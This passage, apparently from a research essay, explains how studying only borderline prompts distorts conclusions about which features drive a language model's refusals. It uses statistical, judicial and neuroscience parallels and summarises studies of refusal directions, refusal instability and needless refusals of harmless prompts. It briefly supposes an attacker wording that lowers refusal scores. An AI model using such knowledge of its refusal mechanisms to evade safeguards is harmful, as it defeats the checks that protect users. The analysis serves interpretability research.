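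Features that are either present or absent can violate the condition badly. Suppose naming a weapon adds 4 to the score, mentioning a novel subtracts 4, asking for instructions adds 1, and b is −0.5. Each feature is present in half of all requests, independently of the others. Across all requests, naming a weapon raises the refusal rate by 48 percentage points and asking for instructions raises it by 13. The band from −1 to 1 keeps only requests in which the weapon and the novel are both present or both absent, so their effects cancel out. Among those requests, the ranking reverses, because naming a weapon makes no difference to the refusal rate while asking for instructions raises it from 38% to 62%. Fitting the features jointly doesn't help, because the weapon and the novel always occur together in the kept sample and no regression can separate their weights.

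### When a relevant feature is missing

A researcher rarely measures everything that affects a decision. Suppose the score is the sum of the two equally weighted features, but the researcher records only how plainly each request names a weapon. Across all requests, this omission does little harm to comparisons between measured features. Stoker notes that a researcher can leave out features and still recover the other weights up to scale if the omitted features are independent of the included ones. Analysing only the requests in the band makes the omitted and included features dependent.

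Suppose naming a weapon contributes 2 to a request's score. The request falls in the band only if asking for instructions contributes between −3 and −1. If naming the weapon contributes 3, asking for instructions must contribute between −4 and −2. Within the band, the contribution from asking for instructions falls by 0.96 on average for each rise of 1 in the weapon's contribution, so the score rises by only 0.04. A researcher who sees only the weapon feature would conclude that a rise of 1 in its contribution moves a request at the threshold from a 50% chance of refusal to 51%. If the other feature stayed the same, the chance would rise to 73%.

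The general result follows from the covariance formula for kept inputs. The slope of X₂ on X₁ in the band is their covariance divided by the variance of X₁:

−(1 − k)w₁w₂/(|w|² − (1 − k)w₁²)

If the researcher regresses the score on X₁ alone, the apparent effect is w₁ plus w₂ times this slope. Writing ρ for w₁²/|w|², the share of the score's variance that the measured feature supplies, this simplifies to

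apparent effect = w₁ × k/(1 − (1 − k)ρ)

The apparent effect equals the true one when the measured feature supplies all the variance (ρ = 1), and is about k times the true one when the feature supplies very little. The same formula holds for a group of independent features fitted together, with ρ as their combined share of the variance. The table gives the percentage of the true effect that remains.

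| Inputs kept | ρ = 10% | ρ = 50% | ρ = 90% | ρ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.25 standard deviations of the mean | 2% | 4% | 17% | 68% |
| Middle half | 16% | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| Within 1 standard deviation of the mean | 31% | 45% | 80% | 98% |
| All inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the narrowest band, omitting features that supply 1% of the score's variance removes about a third of the measured effect. The loss is this large because the kept scores vary so little. Their standard deviation is about one seventh of the original scores' standard deviation, and the omitted features contribute variation with a standard deviation one tenth of the original. Within the band, the omitted features can therefore offset much of the measured features' effect on the score.

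If the features are normally distributed, selection shrinks all their weights in a joint fit by the same factor, so the relative weights are still correct. The absolute weights can't be compared between studies that use bands of different widths or measure different sets of features. If a study finds that a feature barely affects refusal, the main reason may be that the band was narrow.

When features are either present or absent, the apparent effect of one can change sign. Suppose naming a weapon adds 4 to the score, asking for instructions adds 5, and b is −4.6, with each feature again present in half of all requests, independently of the other. The band from −1 to 1 then contains only requests with exactly one of the two features. Those that name a weapon score −0.6, and the model refuses 35% of them. Those that ask for instructions score 0.4, and it refuses 60%. A researcher who studies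 only this band and records only whether a request names a weapon therefore finds that naming one lowers the refusal rate from 60% to 35%, although across all requests it raises the rate from 30% to 67%.

*A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (2023) accounts exactly for this reversal. For each value of the measured features, r is the chance of selection when the decision is yes, divided by the chance when it is no. Logistic regression on the selected sample estimates the population's log-odds of a yes plus the logarithm of r. If r is the same for every value of the features, only the intercept is wrong.

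In the example, r differs greatly between requests that name a weapon and those that don't. Among requests that name a weapon, the filter keeps 26% of the refused ones and 98% of the answered ones, because most of the refused ones also ask for instructions and score far above the band. Among requests that don't name a weapon, it keeps 98% of the refused ones and 29% of the answered ones. The logarithm of r is 2.54 lower for requests that name a weapon. Subtracting 2.54 from the population difference in log-odds, +1.54, gives the −1.00 that the researcher finds. A sign can also reverse if the filter uses a different score from the one behind the decision.

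### When chance settles the decision

Near the threshold, most of the variation in decisions comes from random sampling of the model's outputs. Suppose the refusal probabilities of the kept requests are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The variance of these probabilities is 0.2²/12, or 0.0033, while the variance of a yes-or-no decision is 0.25. The probabilities therefore account for 1.3% of the variance in decisions, and their correlation with the decisions is the square root of that, or 0.12.

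No feature, direction in activation space or trained classifier that uses only the request can exceed this correlation with single decisions in the sample, even if it recovers the refusal probabilities perfectly. A low correlation among ambiguous inputs is therefore poor evidence that a feature is unimportant.

Sampling noise lowers correlations without biasing covariances or regression slopes, since it averages out over many requests. However, it increases the number of requests needed to detect a link. With ten equally weighted features and the wider band from −1 to 1, each feature has a correlation of about 0.013 with a single decision, so a researcher would need about 23,000 kept requests before the correlation reached two standard errors. Across all inputs, the correlation is 0.23, and about 75 requests are enough.

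Sending each request to the model many times measures the decision more precisely. With refusal probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, the refusal rate over ten attempts has a correlation of 0.35 with the underlying probability, compared with 0.76 over a hundred attempts. If the decision comes down to one output token, the researcher can read the log-odds directly from the model instead of sampling. Neither approach corrects for an omitted feature, because the trade-off between features in the band remains however precisely the researcher measures the decision.

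### What regression discontinuity designs rely on

Economists often select cases near a threshold on purpose. In a *regression discontinuity design*, units receive a treatment if their score passes a known cutoff, and researchers compare outcomes just above and just below the cutoff. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) describes a study by Ludwig and Miller of Head Start, an American social programme for children. In 1965, the 300 poorest counties received help in applying for the programme's funds. Ludwig and Miller compared child mortality in counties barely poor enough to qualify for this help with child mortality in counties that barely missed out.

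The comparison works because the two groups of counties should be alike in other respects. *Regression Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2018) requires the average of each background variable to approach the same value from both sides of the cutoff. Researchers test this balance, and an imbalance casts doubt on the design. They also check outcomes that the treatment shouldn't affect. For instance, Ludwig and Miller found that Head Start had no detectable effect on deaths from causes it wasn't expected to change.

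Analysing only requests near the decision threshold makes it harder to see which features drive a model's decisions. Suppose the model always refuses above the threshold and always answers below it. Each feature's average changes smoothly with the score, so requests just above and just below the threshold have nearly the same features on average. With two equally weighted features, the average of each differs by 1.13 standard deviations between refused and answered requests when all requests are included. The gap falls to about 0.18 for scores between −1 and 1, and to 0.018 for scores between −0.1 and 0.1. It disappears at the threshold, even though these two features determine every decision.

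A regression discontinuity design measures what a treatment causes, and it requires everything that came before the treatment to be balanced. It would suit a study of what a refusal leads to, such as whether the user rephrases the request or gives up, but the feature researcher is studying what comes before the decision. The comparison between the two kinds of study is also less exact for sampled decisions, because a refusal probability that rises smoothly with the score has no jump at the threshold for the design to use.

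Cattaneo and Titiunik say the main threat to these designs is that units may adjust their own scores precisely enough to land on the side they prefer. Something similar could happen if people reworded requests just enough to get the model to answer. Requests just below the threshold would then reflect that rewording, and a feature could differ sharply across the threshold because of how people wrote the requests.

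### Sign changes in Shapley values

Collider bias can also arise without discarding any inputs. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) studies it in Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit for a prediction among features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected target when that feature is added to a set of other known features, taken over all such sets. The observational version calculates the expected target by conditioning on the known features' observed values.

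In Martin and Haufe's main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose G equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten (C), plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is independent of breakfast. Martin and Haufe fitted prediction models to three million simulated patients and found that large breakfasts received negative Shapley values, as though eating more carbohydrates made diabetes less likely.

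Both breakfast and diabetes raise glucose, which makes it a collider. Martin and Haufe derive that the probability of diabetes, given a glucose reading G and breakfast carbohydrate C, is roughly the logistic function of 0.4(G − 0.4C − 109). For a patient with a glucose reading of 133, this gives 50% after 60 units of carbohydrate and under 1% after 100, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Without the glucose reading, the probability of diabetes is 15% whatever the patient ate.

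In a second simulation, body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, and its value was positive when it was considered alone. But conditioning on the two other features, blood glucose and average blood sugar, made the overall Shapley values of a high body mass index negative. Both of these features rise with body mass and with diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley, intervenes on the other features instead of conditioning on them, which means it sets their values rather than observing them. This removes the arrows into the collider, so breakfast receives no importance and body mass index regains its positive sign. The method requires a causal diagram of the data, which researchers often lack.

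Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear models, each with eight features and a target. They measured one feature's regression slope alone, with a second feature observed, and with the second feature set by intervention. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the slope far from its original value, while intervening on it left the slope unchanged. In real data on eight proteins, PKC had a slight positive association with the target protein. Its observational Shapley values were mixed or even negative, but its cc-Shapley values stayed positive.

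These experiments don't measure the effect of a band. Martin and Haufe condition on the observed values of other features and average over every case in the data, whereas a band keeps only the inputs whose decision score falls within an interval. The causal structure also differs. In the breakfast example, the target causes a feature, and conditioning on that feature links another feature to the target. In the refusal example, the features cause the score, and selecting on the score links the features to one another.

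Martin and Haufe prove that conditioning and intervening give the same answer when the target causes none of the features and no hidden common cause affects both the target and the features. The toy refusal model meets these conditions if the researcher measures every relevant feature. Its observational and cc-Shapley values would then agree across all requests, but selecting only requests in the band would still create correlations between the features. The experiments do show that conditioning on a collider can reverse a feature's apparent importance, even in simple models with plenty of data.

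Looking at each feature alone avoids this kind of collider bias, but it can miss features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a target that is the product of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and say that neither feature matters alone. This is wrong because the target averages one half when the first feature is 1 and zero when it is 0. The example works if the features take the values −1 and 1 instead.

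*Suppressor variables* pose a related difficulty because they improve a prediction without being associated with the target. Breakfast is one, because a predictor can use it to remove irrelevant variation from the glucose reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which one feature equals the target minus a second, independent feature. Adding the two features recovers the target exactly, so the best linear model weights them equally, even though the second reveals nothing about the target by itself.

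Haufe and colleagues argue that an importance score should be nonzero only for features associated with the target. They report that many popular methods fail this test, including LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives such failures analytically for a problem with two correlated features. Whether Shapley values fail depends on the rule for valuing each set of features.

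The argument is weaker when the target is the model's own decision. A researcher studying what drives refusals wants to find every feature with a nonzero weight, including suppressors. Suppose longer requests tend to name weapons more plainly, with a correlation of 0.6, and the model partly compensates by giving length a weight of −0.6 and naming a weapon a weight of 1. These influences cancel, so length has zero covariance with the score. If the features are normally distributed, comparing refused with answered requests doesn't reveal length's influence, either across all requests or in the band. Fitting both features jointly recovers its weight in either sample.

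## Which features disappear because they matter only in clear cases?

A feature can strongly affect a model's decisions and still be undetectable among ambiguous inputs in three ways. A *decisive feature* pushes every input that contains it out of the ambiguous band. A *gated feature* has an effect only when other evidence is already strong. A feature involved in an *interaction* affects different inputs differently, so its effect near the threshold may differ from its effect elsewhere.

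### Decisive features

Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing are

S = −2 + 8V + B

V is 1 if the request mentions a nerve agent and 0 if it doesn't. B represents everything else in the request and ranges from 0 to 4. Without a nerve agent, the score is between −2 and 2, and the model refuses between 12% and 88% of the time. With one, the score is at least 6, and the model refuses more than 99.7% of the time.

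A researcher now keeps only the requests that the model refuses between 40% and 60% of the time, which have scores from −0.41 to 0.41. None of them mentions a nerve agent, so V is 0 throughout the sample. Its covariance with the decision is therefore zero, and no regression can estimate its weight. Yet among all requests, if B is spread evenly over its range, the model refuses 99.9% of those that mention a nerve agent and only 50% of the others. If half of all requests mention one, V accounts for a third of the variance in the model's decisions.

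The nerve-agent feature would disappear from the band even with a weight far below 8. Any weight above 2.41 puts even the mildest request involving a nerve agent above the band. With a weight of 2.5, that request scores 0.5, and the model refuses it only 62% of the time. So a feature can disappear from a narrow band even when it is far from settling the decision.

Real data rarely have such neat limits. Suppose the rest of the score is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and mentioning a nerve agent still adds 8. The band keeps about 0.3% of the requests that mention one and 11% of those that don't. If 10% of all requests mention a nerve agent, a sample of 900 kept requests would contain about three of them. They would be unusual, because each must contain enough evidence of innocence to lower its score by about 8. The model would refuse them about half the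 time, as it does the rest of the sample, so the researcher might conclude that nerve agents make no difference.

A decisive feature violates *overlap*, the condition that every kind of input in the population has some chance of entering the analysed sample. The researcher can detect this by comparing how often each feature occurs before and after filtering, but not by looking at the kept requests alone.

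Research on legal precedent offers a close parallel. Some of it suggests that precedent does little to constrain the US Supreme Court. The chapter *Stare Decisis and the Selection Effect* argues that this research is unreliable because, if precedent were strong, only the closest cases would reach the Court, and precedent constrains the justices least in those cases. Precedent would therefore look weak in the Court's cases even if it settled most disputes in the country.

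Kastellec and Lax (2008), in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, used a simulation to measure the effect of studying close cases. They took lower-court cases about police searches, assigned a true weight to each relevant fact, such as whether the search was of a home, and drew outcomes from the resulting probabilities. They then fitted logistic regressions to samples of 300 cases, 1,000 times for each way of choosing the sample. In random samples, five of the nine facts were significant almost every time. The results were worse when 120 of the 300 cases were close ones, with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, even though the other 180 were chosen at random.

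Those regressions included every fact, and the choice of close cases depended only on the facts. The selection therefore only made the estimates less precise, and the random cases kept the facts from disappearing altogether. A sample of only close cases would have no random cases to prevent that.

### Refusals that change between runs

The decisive route assumes that blatant features make real requests clear. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets to four chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

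A prompt's *stability index* is the share of its 20 responses that have the most common label. It is 1 if the model does the same thing every time, and close to one third if the labels are evenly split. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label.

Prompts with words such as "hack", "bomb" or "kill" were more stable, and the presence of such words had a correlation of 0.18 with the index. The decisive route predicts this direction, since a researcher who kept only unstable prompts would lose a larger share of the prompts with these words. But a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in stability, so there must be many unstable prompts with these words and many stable prompts without them. Larsen tested several prompt characteristics and calls the analysis exploratory.

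Topic may also explain part of the correlation. The 112 requests about copyright were by far the least stable, with an average index of 0.57, and a request for song lyrics is unlikely to mention a bomb. The 15 prompts about self-harm averaged 0.99, and none fell below 0.8, Larsen's cutoff for instability. The self-harm group is small, and Larsen sorted the prompts into topics by keyword. Still, a researcher who kept only the unstable prompts would have many copyright requests but none about self-harm, and so could not learn from them how the models recognise self-harm.

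The index is also an imperfect measure of ambiguity. It equals 1 both for prompts the model always answers and for prompts it always refuses, and it pools responses from different temperatures. More importantly, Larsen studied the words in the prompts and did not test internal features. The study makes it more plausible that blatant features remove requests from the band, but it doesn't show that any feature inside these models is decisive.

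### Gated features

A gated feature can be common in the band and still look idle. Let H be the model's evidence that a request is harmful, on a scale from 0 to 6, and let Q be 1 if the request asks for exact quantities. Suppose Q matters only when the evidence of harm is strong:

S = −3 + H + 3Q, if H is at least 5

S = −3 + H, otherwise

The band from −1 to 1 contains requests with H between 2 and 4. Some of them ask for exact quantities (Q), but this doesn't change their scores, so a regression on the kept requests gives Q a weight of zero. That weight is correct for those requests, and a larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in it. At H = 5, however, Q raises the refusal rate from 88% to 99.3%.

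Those 11 percentage points matter most when something else pushes the score down. Suppose an attacker finds a wording that lowers any score by 3. The model then refuses 88% of requests with H = 5 that ask for quantities, but only 27% of those that don't. A researcher who had dismissed Q could not explain the difference.

Comparing feature frequencies before and after filtering would reveal the missing nerve agent but not this problem. If Q is unrelated to H, it is as common in the band as anywhere else. The sample lacks only inputs that combine Q with strong evidence of harm, and a researcher would need to suspect the gate before looking for them.

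Studies of refusal make gates plausible but don't demonstrate one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers, while the largest changes that accompany refusal come in its late layers. The harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds harmfulness encoded at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Without those formatting tokens, Llama 3 refused 59% of harmful instructions instead of 96%, and Llama 2 refused 85% instead of 100%.

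If a model recognises harm and refuses in separate steps, a feature could influence the refusal step only when the evidence of harm is strong. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a commitment to refuse, and the model determines the type of refusal afterwards. Features that determine the type might then act only after that commitment, although they would affect what kind of refusal the model gives and not whether it refuses. Showing that a feature acts only when the evidence is strong would require measuring its effect at several levels of evidence.

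### The oatmeal example

A gate is an extreme interaction because the feature has no effect on one side of it. In other interactions, the effect changes sign. *Local Case-Control Sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) gives a hypothetical example in which changing the sample can reverse a study's conclusion because of such a sign change.

In their example, 10% of people have a family history of a rare disease, and half of people eat oatmeal, regardless of family history. Oatmeal lowers the log-odds of disease by 5 for people without a family history and raises them by 3 for people with one. A researcher fits a logistic regression with one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history, but no term for their combination. The oatmeal coefficient therefore has to summarise both effects, −5 and +3.

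The researcher may use the whole population or sample equal numbers of *cases*, who have the disease, and *controls*, who don't. Epidemiologists often use the second method when a disease is rare. The table compares the two methods.

| Family history | Eats oatmeal | Share of population | Log-odds, whole population | Chance of disease | Log-odds, equal sampling | Chance of disease in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
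| No | No | 45% | −5 | 0.7% | −1.0 | 28% |
| No | Yes | 45% | −10 | 0.005% | −6.0 | 0.3% |
| Yes | No | 5% | −4 | 1.8% | 0.0 | 51% |
| Yes | Yes | 5% | −1 | 27% | 3.0 | 95% |

(The original table prints 0.37 for the chance of disease in the last group, but log-odds of −1 give 0.27. The last two columns here are recalculated from the correct value, and the coefficients below agree with it.)

In the whole population, the oatmeal coefficient is 1.4, so oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by about 4. In a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, it is −0.83, so oatmeal appears to cut the odds by more than half.

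Equal sampling keeps every case but only about one in 57 of the healthy people. This raises the log-odds by about 4.0 in every group, so the true effects of oatmeal are still −5 and +3. It does change how much each group counts in the fit, because logistic regression matches probabilities, not log-odds, and a given change in log-odds has the most effect on a probability near one half.

In the whole population, people without a family history almost never get the disease. An oatmeal coefficient of 1.4 has the wrong sign for them, but it puts their predicted chance of disease off by only about half a percentage point. The model gains more by matching the rise from 1.8% to 27% with oatmeal among people with a family history. After equal sampling, the disease rate among people without a family history is 28% for those who don't eat oatmeal and 0.3% for those who do, so a positive coefficient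 would fit them badly. People with a family history who don't eat oatmeal make up only 5% of the sample, so there is little data for comparing them with the oatmeal eaters in that group, and the coefficient that best fits the whole sample is now negative.

Case-control sampling and a band both change which inputs carry weight, though the first selects by outcome and the second by closeness to the threshold. Fithian and Hastie point out that logistic regression already gives the highest priority to inputs with a probability near one half. A band goes further by giving inputs outside it no weight.

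The band can also do damage that is harder to repair. In the oatmeal example, a regression with a term for the combination would recover −5 and +3 from either sample, because all four groups are present in both. If a band excludes one of the groups, the data can't show what happens there, whatever terms the researcher adds. (Fithian and Hastie use the example to motivate their own remedy, local case-control sampling, which favours cases whose outcomes are surprising.)

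*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) offers some direct evidence that features act differently on clear inputs inside a language model. Zhang and colleagues identified a direction in Qwen3.5-4B's activations along which harmful words tend to push them. They then appended each of 71,583 words to two sets of harmless prompts and measured how far it pushed the activations in that direction. The model needlessly refused the 48 prompts in one set and answered the 40 in the other almost every time. The two sets' word rankings correlated at only 0.32, although each ranking was highly reproducible when its prompts were split in half. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile on the refused prompts and the 70th on the answered ones, while "shoot" was at the 91st and 25th.

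Zhang and colleagues also appended 40 words to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. The ranking from refused prompts correlated at 0.92 with the changes in refusal, compared with 0.55 for the ranking from answered prompts. This suggests that a study of clear answers would be a poor guide to close cases, and there is no reason to expect a study of close cases to be a better guide to clear ones.

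The comparison has flaws, however. The refused prompts averaged 19 words and the answered ones ran from 90 to 170, so the sets differed in length as well as closeness to refusal. Zhang and colleagues also chose 16 of the 40 test words because two rankings disagreed about them, which exaggerates the gap. And some words that ranked high only on the answered prompts, such as "phytoplankton", had no effect on refusal, so part of the disagreement concerns pushes that don't affect the model's behaviour.

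### Is it an error if the question was about close cases?

A researcher might reply that none of this is an error, because clear cases are irrelevant to a study of what tips close ones. Research on discrimination offers a good argument for this view. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) examines tests that compare outcomes across groups, such as how often borrowers repay their loans. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank may be demanding more of them. But suppose the bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and approved applicants have an average chance of 95% in one group and 85% in the other (invented figures). The repayment rates then differ although the standard is the same, because one group has more applicants far above it. Averages that include clear cases can therefore mislead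 someone who wants to know where the threshold is.

This supports asking a local question, but not discarding the clear cases. Simoiu and colleagues propose a test that estimates the thresholds and the risk distributions together, and they apply it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

Some questions about refusal also concern borderline cases, such as how to reduce needless refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that safety training teaches models to associate refusal with harmless parts of harmful queries, such as requests for help. Models were more likely to refuse benign queries whose internal representations were close to those of these triggers. A phrase like "explain the steps" might lead a model to refuse a borderline request but make no noticeable difference to one about nerve agents, so a developer looking for such phrases should study borderline requests.

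But the question of what tips close cases has two meanings. One is which features distinguish refused requests from answered ones within the band. In the nerve agent example, only B does, since V never varies there. The other is which change would tip a close request. Adding a nerve agent to a request with a score of 0 raises its chance of refusal from 50% to 99.97%, while raising B to its maximum raises it to only 88%. V is therefore the best answer to the second question, even though it is irrelevant to the first. Researchers can't learn this from the band alone, because adding a nerve agent moves the request out of it.

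Limiting the question to close cases also doesn't correct a distorted link between a feature and the decision. In the earlier example with an omitted feature, the refusal rate estimated from the kept requests was 51%, but changing the measured feature alone would give 73%.

If the analysis includes every relevant feature, a result from the band supports claims about what separates refused from answered requests in that band, and predictions for similar requests there. It can also show that the model uses a feature at least sometimes, for example if changing that feature in borderline requests changes which ones the model refuses. This holds even if the size of the effect is different outside the band.

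Analysing only the inputs a model is unsure about doesn't support the claim that the model ignores a feature, or a ranking of what the model relies on overall. Such a ranking also needs a stated population, because a feature's share of the variance depends on how common it is. V accounts for a third of the variance in decisions if half of all requests mention a nerve agent, but only 0.1% if one in a thousand does, even though its effect on a request that mentions one is the same in both cases.

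A result from the band also doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed a feature from the model. Removing V would change no decision in the band, so a test on ambiguous requests would reveal no problem. But the model would then refuse only half of the requests that mention a nerve agent, down from 99.9%.

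## Does it matter how the ambiguous inputs were chosen?

A filter creates false links among the variables that influence it, which can include chance variation as well as features. Researchers can find ambiguous inputs by building ones that favour neither decision, reading the model's own score, asking people or another model to judge them, or running each input a few times and keeping those with mixed results. These filters may select many of the same inputs, but they depend on different variables and so cause different errors.

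### Stimuli that favour neither choice

Neuroscientists build ambiguous inputs to find out which neurons are linked with an animal's decisions. Krug, Curnow and Parker (2016), in *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions*, trained macaque monkeys to judge which way a cylinder of moving dots was rotating. Small differences between the images shown to the two eyes determined which dots appeared to be in front, and therefore which way the cylinder appeared to rotate. On some trials the images had no such differences, so nothing in them favoured either answer, and the monkeys received a reward on a random half of these trials. During the task, an electrode recorded a single neuron in V5/MT, an area of visual cortex that responds to motion.

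The usual measure of the link is *choice probability*, the chance that the neuron fired more on a random trial where the monkey chose clockwise than on a random trial where it chose counterclockwise. A value of 0.5 means no link. Krug and colleagues calculated choice probability only from the ambiguous trials.

Using only the ambiguous picture differs from using the band, although both discard clear trials. *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* notes that neurons respond differently to repeated presentations of the same stimulus, and choice probability relates this variation to the choice. Suppose each neuron's activity is a fixed response to the picture plus noise, and the monkey decides by comparing a weighted sum of these activities with a threshold. Using only the ambiguous picture holds the fixed responses constant. The noise arises after the experimenter has chosen the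 picture, so this selection doesn't affect it, and neurons with independent noise remain independent.

The stimulus is a common cause of the neurons' activity and the choice. Across all trials, every neuron that prefers clockwise motion would correlate with clockwise choices, whether or not the monkey's brain uses that neuron to choose. Holding the stimulus fixed removes this confounding. The collider problem would appear only if the experimenter also discarded trials on which the weighted sum, including noise, ended up far from the threshold. In the remaining trials, higher activity in one of two equally weighted neurons would go with lower activity in the other, as happens with two features in the band.

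Pictures made of random dots vary slightly between trials, and this variation could affect both the neurons and the choice. *Decision-related feedback in visual cortex lacks spatial selectivity* checked for this by removing the variation, and the correlations between neural activity and choice remained similar.

The method avoids selection bias, but it can still attribute influence to neurons that don't affect the decision. If one neuron alone drives the decision and a second neuron's noise has a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, the second neuron's activity will also have a correlation of 0.6 with the decision variable. *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* also points out that signals can travel back from the decision to sensory areas. A choice probability above 0.5 may therefore reflect a consequence of the decision.

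### What one ambiguous stimulus misses

A result from one ambiguous stimulus may not hold for clearer stimuli. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, derive how choice probability should change as the stimulus becomes clearer. In their threshold model, the animal makes one choice if a continuous decision variable exceeds a threshold and the other choice if it doesn't. A neuron's *choice correlation*, CC, is the correlation between its activity and that variable when the stimulus is fixed. If p is the probability of the first choice, then for weak links

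choice probability ≈ ½ + (√2/π) × h(p) × CC

h(p) = √(2π) φ(z)/(4p(1 − p))

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. The factor h(p) is 1 when p = 0.5 and about 1.22 when p = 0.9.

The factor rises because a rare choice requires an unusual value of the decision variable. With an ambiguous stimulus, the variable's averages for the two choices are 1.60 standard deviations apart. When the animal makes the first choice 90% of the time, the variable averages 1.75 standard deviations below its mean on the rare trials and 0.20 above it on the rest, a gap of 1.95. For a neuron with a choice correlation of 0.2, this raises the choice probability from 0.59 to 0.61. Such a small change is hard to detect in a single neuron, because with 30 trials at p = 0.9, only three are likely to have the rare choice, and Chicharro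 and colleagues put the standard error of the choice probability at about 0.18.

They looked for the effect in recordings that Britten and colleagues made from the same motion area while monkeys judged which way dots were moving. They sorted trials into five bins by how often the monkeys made each choice, and 107 neurons had enough trials in every bin. In the 74 neurons whose average choice probability was above 0.5, choice probability rose as the stimulus became clearer. Such a rise would be very unlikely by chance if the true pattern were flat (p = 0.0006). The model predicts a fall for the other 33 neurons. The test found no significant change in them, but it had less power because there were fewer neurons and their links to choice were weaker.

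On average, choice probability rose more than h(p) predicts, and it rose more for motion in a neuron's preferred direction than for motion in the opposite direction. Chicharro and colleagues found that this average combined two groups of neurons. In the larger group, choice probability rose on both sides of the ambiguous stimulus, while in the smaller group it rose on one side and fell on the other.

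Chicharro and colleagues explain the smaller group by proposing that the responses of the whole population grow and shrink together from moment to moment. If so, neurons in this group with more of this shared variation should have steeper patterns. They did, and the correlation between predicted and observed slopes was 0.58. But the predicted slopes were on average more than ten times too steep, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

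A researcher who used only the ambiguous stimulus would miss these differences. Under the shared-variation model, a neuron can have a choice probability below 0.5 at one end of the stimulus range and above 0.5 at the other, and so look unrelated to the choice when the stimulus is in the middle of the range. Averaging over all stimuli could also hide the relationship. When Chicharro and colleagues fitted a model of firing rates with a single coefficient for choice, the smaller group appeared not to be driven by choice.

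The results can differ between two ambiguous stimuli. Krug and colleagues tested each neuron with two cylinders at different orientations, only one of which had dots moving in the neuron's preferred direction. Some neurons could distinguish the directions of rotation of both cylinders, but their activity was related differently to the monkey's choice for each cylinder.

### Many samples from one prompt

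The equivalent experiment on a language model uses an ambiguous prompt in place of the ambiguous cylinder. The researcher sends the same prompt many times, then compares the runs that end in refusal with those that end in an answer. This comparison doesn't create false dependence as long as the researcher keeps every run.

However, comparing repeated runs of one prompt can't show which features of the prompt matter. A model computes its activations for the prompt before it samples any token, so they are the same in every run. A feature such as how plainly the prompt names a weapon doesn't vary between runs, so it can't covary with the decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) suggests how much this leaves out. It trained linear classifiers on two reasoning models' activations from before the first reasoning token. On two benchmarks, the classifiers predicted with over 90% accuracy whether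 a model would call a tool, but that accuracy comes from comparing different prompts. Such a classifier would make the same prediction for every run of one prompt.

Larsen found that between 5% and 12% of prompts received more than one label across five runs, even with the temperature at 0, where a model always picks the most likely token. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences between runs caused by rounding in the hardware, and partly to inconsistency in the model that labelled the responses.

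Apart from rounding, the randomness in a language model enters when it samples a token, whereas the noise in a monkey's brain arises in the neurons that feed the decision. Suppose a chat model without a chain of thought can start its reply to a prompt with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and this word settles whether it refuses. The activations before that word are the same whether the model refuses or answers, and those after it differ greatly only because the word is already part of the text.

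In reasoning models, the chain of thought also varies between runs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* sampled five chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each chain, and found that outcomes varied much less once the chain was fixed. For one prompt about identity theft, it tested different opening sentences with 15 continuations each. The average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the model began by trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, and 0 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it.

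Activations within a chain of thought can carry information about a decision the model hasn't yet written down. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, recorded activations at the end of each sentence and estimated the probability of each behaviour from ten continuations. Linear classifiers trained on these activations identified the more likely behaviour with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and the behaviour.

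Classifiers trained only on activations from the final answer were much worse at this, especially early in the chain. They had learned to detect behaviour already present in the text. A researcher who compares refused and answered runs should therefore use activations from before the refusal appears. The test also included many prompts, so some of the 64% to 91% accuracy may come from distinguishing between prompts rather than between different chains from the same prompt.

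### Selecting by the model's own score

Filtering prompts by the model's own score conditions on a collider, so a selected prompt with more of one feature tends to have less of another. Whether this damages a study depends on what the researcher compares afterwards.

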